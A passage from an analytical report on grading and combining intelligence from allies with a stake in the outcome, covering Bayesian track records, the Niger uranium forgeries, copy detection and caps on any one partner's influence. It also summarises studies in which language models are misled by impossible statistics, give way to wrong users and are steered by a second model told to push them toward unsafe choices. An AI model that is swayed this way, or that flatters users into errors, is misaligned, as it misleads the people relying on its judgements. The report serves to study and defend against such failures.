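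Each partner should also have a separate reliability rating for each subject it reports on. Samet suggested separate ratings for different kinds of information from one source, and the case is stronger for allies, whose interests change with the subject. A partner with an excellent record on shipping may have no record on its rival's warehouses.

### What nine out of ten is worth

A partner's record on a subject is the number of its reports that have been checked and the number that proved true. If the receiver has checked ten and nine were true, storing only "90%" leaves out how uncertain that estimate is. A partner that is right 70% of the time would score nine or ten out of ten about one time in seven.

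The beta distribution shows how much the count leaves open. It is a curve over every possible value of the partner's true success rate, with two parameters, *a* and *b*. A receiver that knows nothing in advance can start with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, which makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Each true report adds 1 to *a*, and each false one adds 1 to *b*. Nine true and one false give *a* = 10 and *b* = 2. The average of the curve, which is also the chance that the next report of the same kind will be true, is:

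*a* / (*a* + *b*) = 10 / 12 ≈ 83%

The 95% probability range is 59% to 98%. In Samet's experiment, captains gave a C source an average figure of 57% and an A source 86%, so ten checked reports barely separate the two grades.

| Reports checked | True | Chance that the next is true | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 80% | 40% to 99% |
| 10 | 9 | 83% | 59% to 98% |
| 30 | 27 | 88% | 74% to 96% |
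| 100 | 90 | 89% | 83% to 94% |

Keeping records by subject makes this worse, because it divides a small count into smaller ones. A receiver can borrow from the partner's wider record by treating it as a few extra reports. If the overall record of 83% counts as four reports (3.33 true and 0.67 false), and only one of the partner's three checked reports on warehouses was true, the estimate for warehouses is (3.33 + 1) / (4 + 3), or 62%, instead of the 40% that the three reports give alone. But borrowing makes sense only between subjects where the partner's stake is similar. Otherwise the partner's honesty about ships will raise the estimate for its claims about a rival, which separate records are meant to prevent.

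Even a long record can mislead, because the share of true reports depends on the questions as well as the partner. The honest partner in the warehouse example says yes in 80% of cases where the answer is yes, and in 10% of cases where it is no (its false alarm rate). If yes and no are equally likely, 89% of its yeses will be right. On the warehouses, where missile parts are rare, only 47% will be. A system that treated the partner as about 90% reliable there would be badly wrong, even though no one had lied. The receiver needs to store both rates, and it can estimate the false alarm rate only from cases where the true answer turned out to be no.

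Checked reports are also a poor sample of the rest, because checks go to the claims that are easy to check. Suppose a partner sends 80 reports on things a satellite can see and is right about 95% of them. It also sends 20 on what lies inside buildings and is right about half. If the receiver checks 18 from the first group and 2 from the second, it can expect about 18 of the 20 to be true and will record 90% accuracy. That is about right for the satellite reports, but the warehouse report belongs to the group with 50% accuracy.

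Strike decisions also distort the sample of reports that get checked. A strike may destroy the evidence of what a building held, and if the commander decides against one, often nobody ever looks. The partner can usually guess which reports the receiver can check and take more care with those. A partner building trust for one large lie will have a clean record until it tells that lie.

The best protection is to choose reports for checking at random, as an auditor samples invoices, and to sample more heavily from those where the partner had something to gain. If a check is inconclusive, the receiver should record the case as unresolved and keep it in the total. For example, if 20 reports were checked and 9 proved true, 1 proved false and 10 could not be settled, the success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, before allowing for chance.

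### Letters or numbers

Samet concluded that graders should replace the two grades with a single probability based on everything known about the report, including its source's record. Of his 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale, although most blamed the present difficulties on the officers rather than on the scales. For software, a probability has the drawback that it already includes the grader's estimate of how likely the claim was before the report came in. If two officers start from the same background evidence and each write 80%, a program that treats these as separate evidence will count the background twice. The likelihood ratio leaves out the starting estimate, so it is the better number to store, and the screen can still show people a probability.

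Some intelligence analysts have long resisted numbers. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, found that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "a serious possibility" had meant anything from 20% to 80%. He then tried to fix the meanings of such words in a table, which put "probable" at 75%, give or take 12 points. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, called his opponents "poets", but according to the CIA's own note on the essay, his efforts did not prevail. His opponents' main argument, which deserves an answer, is that a judgement about a secret matter is uncertain in ways that nobody has measured, and a figure such as "72%" wrongly suggests that somebody has.

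Samet raised a more practical doubt about whether officers could give probabilities that matched events. About 70% of the reports they rate 70% likely to be true should prove true, and he expected "formidable problems" in achieving this. He proposed computer training with feedback on past judgements. Such feedback is scarce in intelligence work, for the same reasons that track records are short.

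Numerical weights can also cause diplomatic friction. A colleague can explain away a grade of B, but a partner that learns the receiver's software gives its reports a weight of 2.3 and another ally's a weight of 8 will want to know why.

Letter grades with a sentence of explanation may be good enough for a document that one officer writes and another reads, especially since officers agree on the order of the grades. But a decision-support system that ranks targets can't compare a B2 with a C1 until someone writes a table converting them to numbers, and every ranking will then depend on one programmer's guess. It is more honest to enter the numbers openly, with their ranges. An entry of "59% to 98%, from ten checked reports" doesn't give a false sense of precision, and a reviewer can later test it against what happened, which is impossible with "usually".

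### Software that assigns the grades

Language models are an obvious way to grade thousands of reports a day, but there seems to be little public testing of them with Admiralty grades or allied reports. The nearest evidence comes from journalism. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three language models the home-page text of 2,302 news sites and asked them to label each outlet reliable or unreliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets against set criteria.

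The models rated as unreliable between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini rejected a third of them. Of the outlets that a second rating service placed in the middle, GPT-4o mini rated 75% unreliable, Llama 3.1 66%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half. All three rejected reliable outlets on the political right much more often than reliable outlets in the centre or on the left.

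These models date from 2024, and today's would probably make fewer errors, but how the models graded matters more here than their error rates. They had only each outlet's home page, so they couldn't check its corrections or ownership, which human raters also assess. Their stated reasons were largely about style, such as "neutral tone" for reliable sites and "sensationalism" for unreliable ones. A partner's intelligence service writes in a neutral tone whether or not its report is true, so a model that grades from the text alone would tend to give it a higher grade. A militia commander's excited message from the front might get a lower grade for the same reason, even if he had seen everything himself.

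The political skew suggests a further risk that a model's own opinion of a country would affect the grade. An operator can test for this by giving the model the same report twice with only the supplier's name changed. If the credibility grade changes, the model is, like most of Samet's captains, letting the source influence a judgement that NATO doctrine says should be independent of it.

It is safer to give the software the tasks that need no judgement. It can look up the partner's record on the subject, compute the range, copy the interest field from the map and block a grade of 1 when the only support comes from the same informant. Dover observes that decades of attempts to make source checking systematic have not removed the need for human judgement. In the warehouse case, the one question that needs judgement is whether a dock worker would know what was in the crates, and an officer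 can ask the partner.

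## Combining reports without counting one origin twice

Suppose partner B now also tells the receiver that the warehouse holds missile parts. If partners A and B are both honest, with the error rates used earlier, and reached their answers separately, each "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 8. The receiver can multiply them:

(1/9) × 8 × 8 = 64/9

Those odds are a probability of 88%. But if B is only repeating what A told it, B would have said yes whether or not the building held any parts. Its answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 47%. Counting a repeated report as a separate one also overstates the probability after the discount for interest. If each partner has a 30% chance of saying yes regardless of the facts, each "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, so two separate reports give 38%, while one report and its repetition give 21%.

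In circular reporting, one original report arrives through several channels and looks like several reports. This can happen without anyone lying, as when partners share reports with each other, an informant sells his story twice, or the receiver's own map is sent to an ally and comes back as the ally's assessment. Software that multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the reports it receives will soon undo any discount for a source's interests. For example, five copies of the report with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 bring the estimate back up to 88%.

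### The uranium papers from Niger

In October 2001 the CIA circulated a report from a foreign service, widely said to be Italy's, that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. Two more reports from the same service followed in February and March 2002, and the February one included what the service called the verbatim text of the agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its own paper from the February report, and Vice President Dick Cheney read that paper and asked the CIA for its view. The CIA replied that the information lacked crucial details and, correctly, that it came exclusively from one foreign service.

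Independent sources became harder to count in November 2002, when a French official told the State Department that France also had information on an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and believed it. France seemed to be a separate source. The following February the CIA asked a foreign service, whose name is redacted, to confirm that its information on Niger had not come from another service. The service replied that the information was of "national origin". On 4 March 2003 the United States learned that France had relied on the same documents the Americans held. Three days later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) announced that the documents were forgeries. One of them referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA concluded that its three original reports also came from the forged documents.

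The forgery was more believable because part of its story was true. Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican visited Niger in 1999, and American analysts noticed that the February report matched what they already knew about his trip. But a forger who had heard of the visit would have included it, so the match was weak evidence of a uranium sale.

Britain has always maintained that it had separate evidence. *Niger Uranium, Some Background III* (2005) reproduces part of the Butler Review, the official British inquiry of 2004, which found that Britain had intelligence from several sources about the purpose of the 1999 visit, and that the forged papers were not available to the government when it made its assessment. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter of the later Chilcot inquiry, records that Britain's Secret Intelligence Service counted two independent sources and said that the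 IAEA's doubts did not affect its view of the second. It also records that Britain had not shared this intelligence with the CIA.

Outsiders therefore can't check whether the British sources were separate. Carnegie Endowment (2004), a critical American account, noted that the additional intelligence seemed to concern the same 1999 visit. Rocco Martino, a former Italian agent who was a middleman for the papers, said he had sold them to British and French intelligence, according to RFE/RL. *Italian Denies Link to Niger File* (Los Angeles Times) reports that Italy's spy chief denied his service had helped distribute them. Even if the papers were not available to Britain when it made its assessment, its sources could have depended on them, just as the CIA relied on their contents for a year before it looked at a copy.

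### Tracing reports to their origin

The best defence against double counting is the intake record described earlier, because software can follow each report's derivation links backwards, group the reports that share a source, and give each group one likelihood ratio.

| Item | Where the trail leads |
|---|---|
| Partner A's report | Informant A-17 |
| Partner B's report, citing "allied liaison" | Informant A-17 |
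| The receiver's own assessment, citing A's report | Informant A-17 |
| A news article quoting an official in A's government | Informant A-17 |
| A commercial satellite image of military trucks at the dock | The satellite |

Suppose that each of the first four items would have a likelihood ratio of 2.3 by itself, and that such trucks are three times as likely if the parts are there as if they are not. Multiplying all five ratios gives a 91% probability that the parts are there. Counting A-17 once and the satellite once gives 44%.

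Often the receiver can't trace a report to its origin because a partner won't reveal its source. The receiver can then estimate *d*, the chance that B is only repeating A. The calculation is the same as for a partner that may say yes whatever it has seen, with *d* in place of *q*. The table assumes that both partners are otherwise honest and that A has already said yes.

| Chance that B repeats A (*d*) | What B's "yes" is worth | Estimate after both |
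|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 88% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 79% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 67% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 59% |
| 100% | 1 | 47% |

The receiver can reduce its uncertainty about *d* by asking B whether its report rests on anything another service supplied. B can answer without exposing anyone, but an honest answer may still mislead. If a middleman sells the same forged papers to three services, each can truthfully record that it obtained them itself, and their records won't show the shared origin. The receiver then has to compare the reports' contents.

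When allied systems exchange estimates, a system that sends out an estimate of 44% may also get it back inside a partner's estimate and raise its own as a result. Robots that share measurements have the same problem, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, they exchange only what each new measurement adds, not their full estimates. Allies could do much the same by sending a new photograph instead of an updated probability.

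### Detecting copying from shared mistakes

Two honest partners will often report the same correct detail, because only one version is correct, but they will rarely make the same mistake, because there are many ways to be wrong. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava used this difference to calculate the probability that one source copies another.

Suppose each of two partners gets 20% of details wrong, and each detail has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the partners are independent, both are wrong on 4% of details and give the same wrong answer on 0.4%. If one copies 80% of its details from the other, they share a wrong answer on about 16%.

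| For one detail, the two reports give | If independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

Suppose the receiver has checked ten details reported by two partners and starts with an estimate of 20% that one copies the other. If the partners agree on nine correct details and differ on one, the estimate stays at about 20%. If they agree on eight correct details, share one mistake and differ on one, it rises to 90%. For example, two services that both reported 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday, when it was a Friday, would almost certainly be reading the same papers.

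When nobody has checked the details, the software has to work out which details are true and which sources copy at the same time. It first guesses which sources copy, gives copied answers less weight in a vote on each detail, uses the winning answers to revise its guess, and repeats until the answers stop changing. Dong and colleagues tested this on author lists from 877 online bookshops, using 100 books whose covers they had checked. Simple voting got 71% of the lists right. Weighting shops by their estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copying raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. In a simulation where most sources were copiers, however, weighting by accuracy without detecting copying did worse than simple voting, because copies agree with each other and so look accurate.

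The same researchers added liars to a simulated group of 25 sources, only five of which were independent. When the liars copied everything from a ringleader, even 1,000 of them could not get one false value accepted. When the ringleader was accurate about everything else and the others copied 80% of its values, four liars were enough. Getting five false values accepted took more than 700 liars. Allied partners could well resemble those four liars, since a partner may report accurately for years and then mislead about one building.

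Copying from an accurate source is also hard to detect because it leaves few shared mistakes, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out. Partners who reword a report and change its incidental details remove the rest of the evidence. In the simulation, six liars succeeded when they copied only half of their other values and chose the rest at random.

A shared falsehood can also arise without copying. Two partners that both want the warehouse destroyed may each make up a report of missile parts there, because that claim would trigger a strike. An extension of the method treats popular falsehoods as weaker signs of copying. A shared misspelt street name or wrong crate count is better evidence of a common origin, because neither partner gains anything from the error.

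### Estimating accuracy without known answers

To combine reports from separate origins, the receiver needs to know how accurate each origin is, but it has checked few of its partners' reports. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced a similar problem with patient records, where observers had recorded different answers and nobody knew the true one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the repeated steps of their method, which would run as follows for warehouses.

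1. Take the majority answer for each warehouse as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate from these answers how often each partner says yes when the parts are there and when they are not.
3. Put those rates into Bayes' rule to get a new probability for each warehouse.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three partners make independent errors, and each is equally likely to be wrong about a full warehouse and an empty one. A and B agree on 74% of warehouses, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which measure agreement beyond chance. For A:

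√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

An excess of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. The square root can also be negative, which would make all three partners wrong more often than right, so the method has to assume that they are usually right.

Dawid and Skene's method needs at least three informative sources whose errors are independent once the truth is fixed, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains. Under good conditions, it can handle a few hostile sources. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of them adversarial. With three ratings per item, the method got 88% of items right, compared with 81% for majority voting.

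The assumption of independent errors fails when allies share an interest. Suppose A and B both want strikes on a rival's warehouses and none on a friend's. Each is right only 60% of the time, but they agree with each other on 90% of warehouses. C has no stake and is right 90% of the time, so it agrees with each of them on only 58%. The same calculation estimates that A and B are right 95% of the time and C 59%. The software would then follow the two biased partners and treat the honest one as barely better than chance. Data on more warehouses would reduce the calculated uncertainty around these wrong estimates without correcting them.

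Recent work on language models that judge other models' answers shows how much correlated errors cost. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. For *n* sources whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the usual formula for how many independent sources they are worth is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

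In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the panel's majority vote, because weaker judges with redundant votes could outvote it. Nobody has published how strongly the errors of allied services are correlated. If the correlation were as high as 0.5, six services would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes using a small set of trusted answers to measure both accuracy and shared mistakes. A receiver can build this set from the reports it audits at random. It should record every partner's answer to each audited question to see which partners make mistakes on the same questions. Ten or twenty such questions would expose the error in the example, since A and B would get about 40% of them wrong.

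### Combining numbers when dependence is unknown

Partners also send numbers, such as a convoy's position along a road. Suppose A puts the convoy at kilometre 10 and B puts it at kilometre 12, each with a variance of 4. (Variance is the average squared error, so the typical error here is 2 kilometres.) If the errors are independent, the receiver can average the two positions to get kilometre 11, with a variance of 2. If B took its figure partly from A, a variance of 2 is too small, and the receiver will be too confident in that estimate.

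Covariance intersection avoids this by never assuming independence. Where *P* is a variance and *x* an estimate, the receiver chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and calculates:

1/*P* = *w*/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*P*₂

*x* = *P* × (*w* *x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*) *x*₂/*P*₂)

With equal weights, the combined position is still kilometre 11, but the variance stays at 4. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a similar example with two variances of 1 and attributes the difference from the independent result to not knowing the correlation. *State Estimation* (2026) criticises the method as pessimistic because it treats all sources as fully correlated and can't use any independent information they contain.

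When the reports estimate a single quantity, the weight that gives the smallest variance always puts everything on the more precise partner. The method is more useful when partners are precise about different things. Suppose A's east–west variance is 1 and its north–south variance is 16, while B's are the reverse. Equal weights give a variance of about 1.9 in both directions, far below the 16 in each partner's weaker direction, whatever the dependence between their reports.

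*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) reaches a similar result for a choice between two actions when the world can be in one of two states, such as whether to strike a warehouse that may or may not hold missile parts. If the receiver knows nothing about how its sources are correlated, the strategy with the best guaranteed outcome is to use the best source and ignore the rest. With more than two actions, the safest strategy uses the best source for each comparison between them. These strategies guard against the worst possible correlation, so a receiver that can show that two reports have separate origins should use both.

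The guarantee behind covariance intersection holds only if no source understates its own error, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains. A partner with a reason to mislead can easily break this condition. If B wants a strike further along the road, it can report kilometre 16 with a variance of 0.25, and the method will put all the weight on B and return kilometre 16 with high confidence.

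The receiver should therefore set B's variance itself, using B's past squared errors on that subject, which include any consistent bias as well as random error. It should also not merge estimates that are too far apart. A gap of 6 kilometres is more than twice what the two claimed variances would typically produce, so at least one of the claims is probably wrong, and an analyst should look at both.

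### Capping each partner and leaving it out

Each of these methods can fail without warning, so a system also needs limits that work when the receiver has misjudged how much the reports depend on each other. One such limit is a cap on how far any one partner can move an estimate. Curveball supplied almost 100 reports. If software had given each a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and multiplied them, the combined ratio would have been about 14,000, enough to raise a 10% estimate to 99.9%.

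The chance *q* that a partner would support the claim whether or not it is true limits how much weight its reports can carry. If *q* is 30%, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 3.3, whether the partner sends a single "yes" or a whole file of reports. The cap should apply to each partner as well as to each informant, because a partner could give one man two pseudonyms. Partners that gain from the same decision should also share a cap, since they may distort in the same direction without copying each other. Reports against a partner's interest don't need this limit.

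A cap will sometimes keep an estimate too low when the only ally with access gives a true warning. Sceptical European governments made a similar mistake in 2022 when they discounted warnings about Ukraine. An estimate that reaches its cap should therefore go to an analyst who can look for other evidence.

The receiver can also recompute the estimate with each partner left out. The result depends on what the software removes, as the five items about the warehouse show.

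| Left out | If software multiplies every item | If it counts each origin once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | 44% |
| Only partner A's own report | 81% | 44% |
| Everything that comes from A-17 | 25% | 25% |
| The satellite image | 76% | 21% |

If the software removes only A's own report, the claim still looks well supported because three copies remain. The software must also remove everything derived from A's reports, which requires the same derivation links as the search for a common origin. An officer who sees "44%, or 25% without partner A" knows that the case depends on partner A.

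The CIA in effect carried out this test on the Niger claim in June 2003, three months after the invasion. It told its director that without the forged papers, it no longer had enough reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium from abroad.

Leaving out one partner at a time won't expose two that distort together, because the one that remains still supports the claim. Software can leave out each pair in turn, and ten partners form only 45 pairs, so this takes moments. It can also leave out every partner that the interest map lists as gaining from a strike, and check whether any partner without a stake still supports the claim.

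## Using language models to read reports from interested sources

A cap on a partner's influence works on claims and numbers, but partners mostly send prose. When millions of pages arrive each day, a language model has to turn much of that prose into claims, and it may also write the paragraph a commander reads. Even if the system correctly discounts the warehouse partner's report, it can still mislead the commander if the model's summary presents the report as settled fact.

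No public test seems to cover language models reading allied intelligence from a partner with a stake in the outcome. The nearest evidence comes from sales pitches, office messages and online scams. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of AI in intelligence work that draws on public material. More than twenty of the studies named hallucination, a model's invention of facts, as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete system hallucinated. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that nobody can reproduce. Researchers had tested systems that plan and use tools by themselves only when no one was trying to mislead them. The review recommends that analysts keep responsibility for verification.

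### Motives in short stories and in real advertisements

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models give less weight to a speaker who gains from being believed. In one experiment, sixteen speakers each recommended an option in finance, property or medicine. The speakers differed in how close they were to the listener and in how much they earned from the recommendation. The researchers then correlated each language model's answers with the predictions of a rational model from psychology, which calculates how far a listener should shift toward the recommendation given the speaker's goodwill and payment. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

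GPT-4o scored 0.91, Llama 3.3-70B 0.88, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.85 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.79. Models that reason at length before answering did worse. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the speaker was advising the model itself, but −0.14 when the model was in the position of a decision-support system, helping a user who had received the advice.

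The researchers then used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them only to between 0.03 and 0.31. In most comparisons the models did worse on the longest transcripts than on the shortest. The correlation measures how closely a model's verdict on a product follows from its own ratings of the speaker, so a low correlation means that the speaker's motive had little influence on the verdict, though the verdict may still have been right.

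A partner's report is more like the advertisements than the stories. It is several paragraphs long, most of them accurate, and doesn't mention that its author wants the warehouse destroyed.

### Impossible statistics

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) studied what influences a model's estimate when its sources disagree. They ran more than a million trials on six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting figures, then produced one estimate. The topics were a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

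Only one source's message, an analyst's, varied in style. In some trials the analyst gave only a figure. In others the analyst added a plausible method, with or without statistics, or a method full of irrelevant jargon. The key version paired the plausible method with impossible statistics. For example, the analyst reported 75% retention among 2,400 accounts with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, when a sample of that size would give roughly 73.3% to 76.7%.

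The researchers measured reliance on the analyst on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

Reliance on the analyst is scored so that, if the other sources average 82% and the analyst reports 49%, an estimate of 82% scores 0 and an estimate of 49% scores 1. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, reports with a plausible method and valid statistics raised reliance by 0.445 over reports with only a figure. Adding impossible statistics to the same method raised reliance about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Irrelevant jargon had almost no effect.

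The models could often find the flaw when they saw the claim alone and were told to review it as a statistician. They identified the impossible confidence interval in at least 95% of reviews, an implausibly high correlation in the disease scenario in 20% to 97%, and an impossible p-value in the advertising scenario in at most 23%. But all six models also criticised every valid claim. In the terms of the warehouse example, the fact that a model has raised a concern therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the specific flaw it names is informative.

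Models that noticed the flaw while combining sources often endorsed the analyst anyway. In the retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of those trials. Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Something seems off" about an analyst who reported 49%, then estimated 52% to 55%, even though the other sources averaged about 82%.

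The effect of a plausible method was strongest when no other source agreed with the analyst and nearly vanished when most did. An ally with unique access is often the only source for a claim too. But in the experiment, the other sources contradicted the lone analyst, and a model may behave differently when the others have nothing to report.

Pradhan and Goley also attached remarks about conflicts of interest to the analyst and two of the other sources. Disclosure changed reliance on the analyst by +0.018 on average, about a twenty-fifth of the effect of describing a plausible method. When the analyst stood alone, the change was +0.056. This is weak evidence that models ignore declared interests, because the remarks barely declared any. One analyst added, "Same model I built when I sourced them", and a customer's report included "They came in on the B", meaning the customer had invested in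 an earlier funding round. In the disease scenario, some remarks were closer to credentials, such as having predicted an earlier surge. An analyst's plain statement that a partner wants a strike regardless of what is in the building would be much easier to notice.

### Identifying a weak source without discounting it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separately tested two abilities that a test of final answers would not distinguish. They wrote 500 scenarios in which sources with different records disagreed. A model first had to identify which source had been right more often. In a separate conversation, it chose which source's claim to support, and the researchers then swapped the two records to see whether its choice changed accordingly. They also varied whether supporting reports came from separate observations or from a single one.

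| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Change in choice after swapping records | Change when support was independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

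All six models could identify the better source, but they ranged from using that fact fully to ignoring it. An operator who asks a model "Which of these partners is more reliable?" and gets the right answer therefore learns little about whether its summaries will reflect that answer. GPT-6 Sol's result is also less reassuring than it looks, since a partner can build a good record to exploit it later.

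*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case of the same gap, in which a model can check a proposed answer, explicitly reject it, and still let it determine the final answer. If this holds for intelligence reports, marking a report as doubtful won't be enough, and the software will have to remove it from the model's input.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on tasks that contained traps. The models had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best deal without choosing a scam, or merge the one code change that fixed a security hole. A second model, GPT-5, watched each task and sent advice. The researchers gave GPT-5 the correct answer and told it either to help the first model or to steer it away from that answer.

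Without advice, the models solved about 71% of tasks. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. With malicious advice, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on website tasks but only 10 on code tasks. Yet when asked to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the models gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. The study used only 24 tasks, so the figures for single models are rough, but the average fall is too large to be due to chance.

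### What an instruction to be careful changes

The obvious remedy is to warn the model, and Pradhan and Goley tried three warnings. The mildest told the model to think carefully about all sources and had no meaningful effect. The most specific was a checklist of the kinds of statistical error in the test, but nobody would know in advance which kinds a real report contained. The table shows how much the model relied on a lone analyst before and after it received the checklist.

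| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 to 0.28 | 0.68 to 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 to 0.19 | 0.72 to 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 to 0.38 | 0.40 to 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 to 0.26 | 0.58 to 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.71 to 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism, because every model that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. That description is slightly too harsh, since the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid ones. But Opus and Sonnet discounted a good deal of valid evidence, while Qwen and OLMo came to rely more on the impossible statistics. A general instruction to verify the numbers, without the exact checklist, was less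 effective at separating valid from impossible statistics.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, designed their study to separate judgement from general stubbornness. After each of seven models had answered a question, a simulated user argued for a different answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The researchers computed each model's sensitivity, which is zero if the model gives way equally often whether the user is right or wrong. A model that gave way to 84% of users who were right and 50% of those who were wrong would have a sensitivity of 1.

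GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave way to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. When the user cited a textbook that the model could not consult, five of the seven models gave way more readily, and four got worse at telling whether the user was right. More forceful wording added little. This suggests that, in a partner feed, the phrase "a source with direct access confirms" may sway a model more than insistent wording.

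Telling models to change an answer only for reasons that survived re-examination mostly made them less likely to change it for any reason, good or bad. When users claimed authority, Llama 3.3 70B gave way to wrong users 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also gave way to correct users only 38% of the time, down from 99%. With allied reports, the same instruction could make a model that accepts false claims reject true warnings, as some European governments did in 2022.

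An instruction against double counting can also backfire. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the exact answer. Three agreeing reports from one source have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 if they are copies, the same as a single report, and about 6.4 if their errors are independent.

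The researchers then told the models to count each source once. Where the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the truth. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, and its answers improved. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. An operator who checked only whether a model obeyed would have rated Opus and Sol best. The arithmetic belongs in ordinary software, which can apply the right ratio for each case.

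### Why the results differ

Wu and colleagues found that models discount interested speakers in short stories, while Pradhan and Goley found that a conflict of interest made little difference in office chats. The experiments differ in how clearly they presented the motive. In the stories, the model learned exactly what each speaker earned and was asked about that speaker. In the office chats, only a passing remark hinted at the motive, and the model had to estimate something else. The advertisements fall between the two in clarity, and their results after the researchers added a sentence about incentives also fall between the other two.

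Newer models do better on some of these tests. GPT-6 Sol followed source records perfectly, which no 2025 model in these studies has been shown to do. But newer models also fell for malicious advice in the study by Robinson and colleagues, where the adviser knew the answer and could tailor each message. Static reports in a test set are easier to resist than messages from a partner that can see what persuaded the receiver last time.

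Models seem to resist false claims better when they apply a rule to a status set by software than when they must form a judgement from the text. Basta and colleagues also had the seven models act as customer-service agents, whose rules allowed account changes only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five models never made an unauthorised change, whatever the customer claimed, and completed at least 98% of the authorised ones. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had given way to nearly every user who was wrong in the question test.

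### Keeping the weighing out of the model

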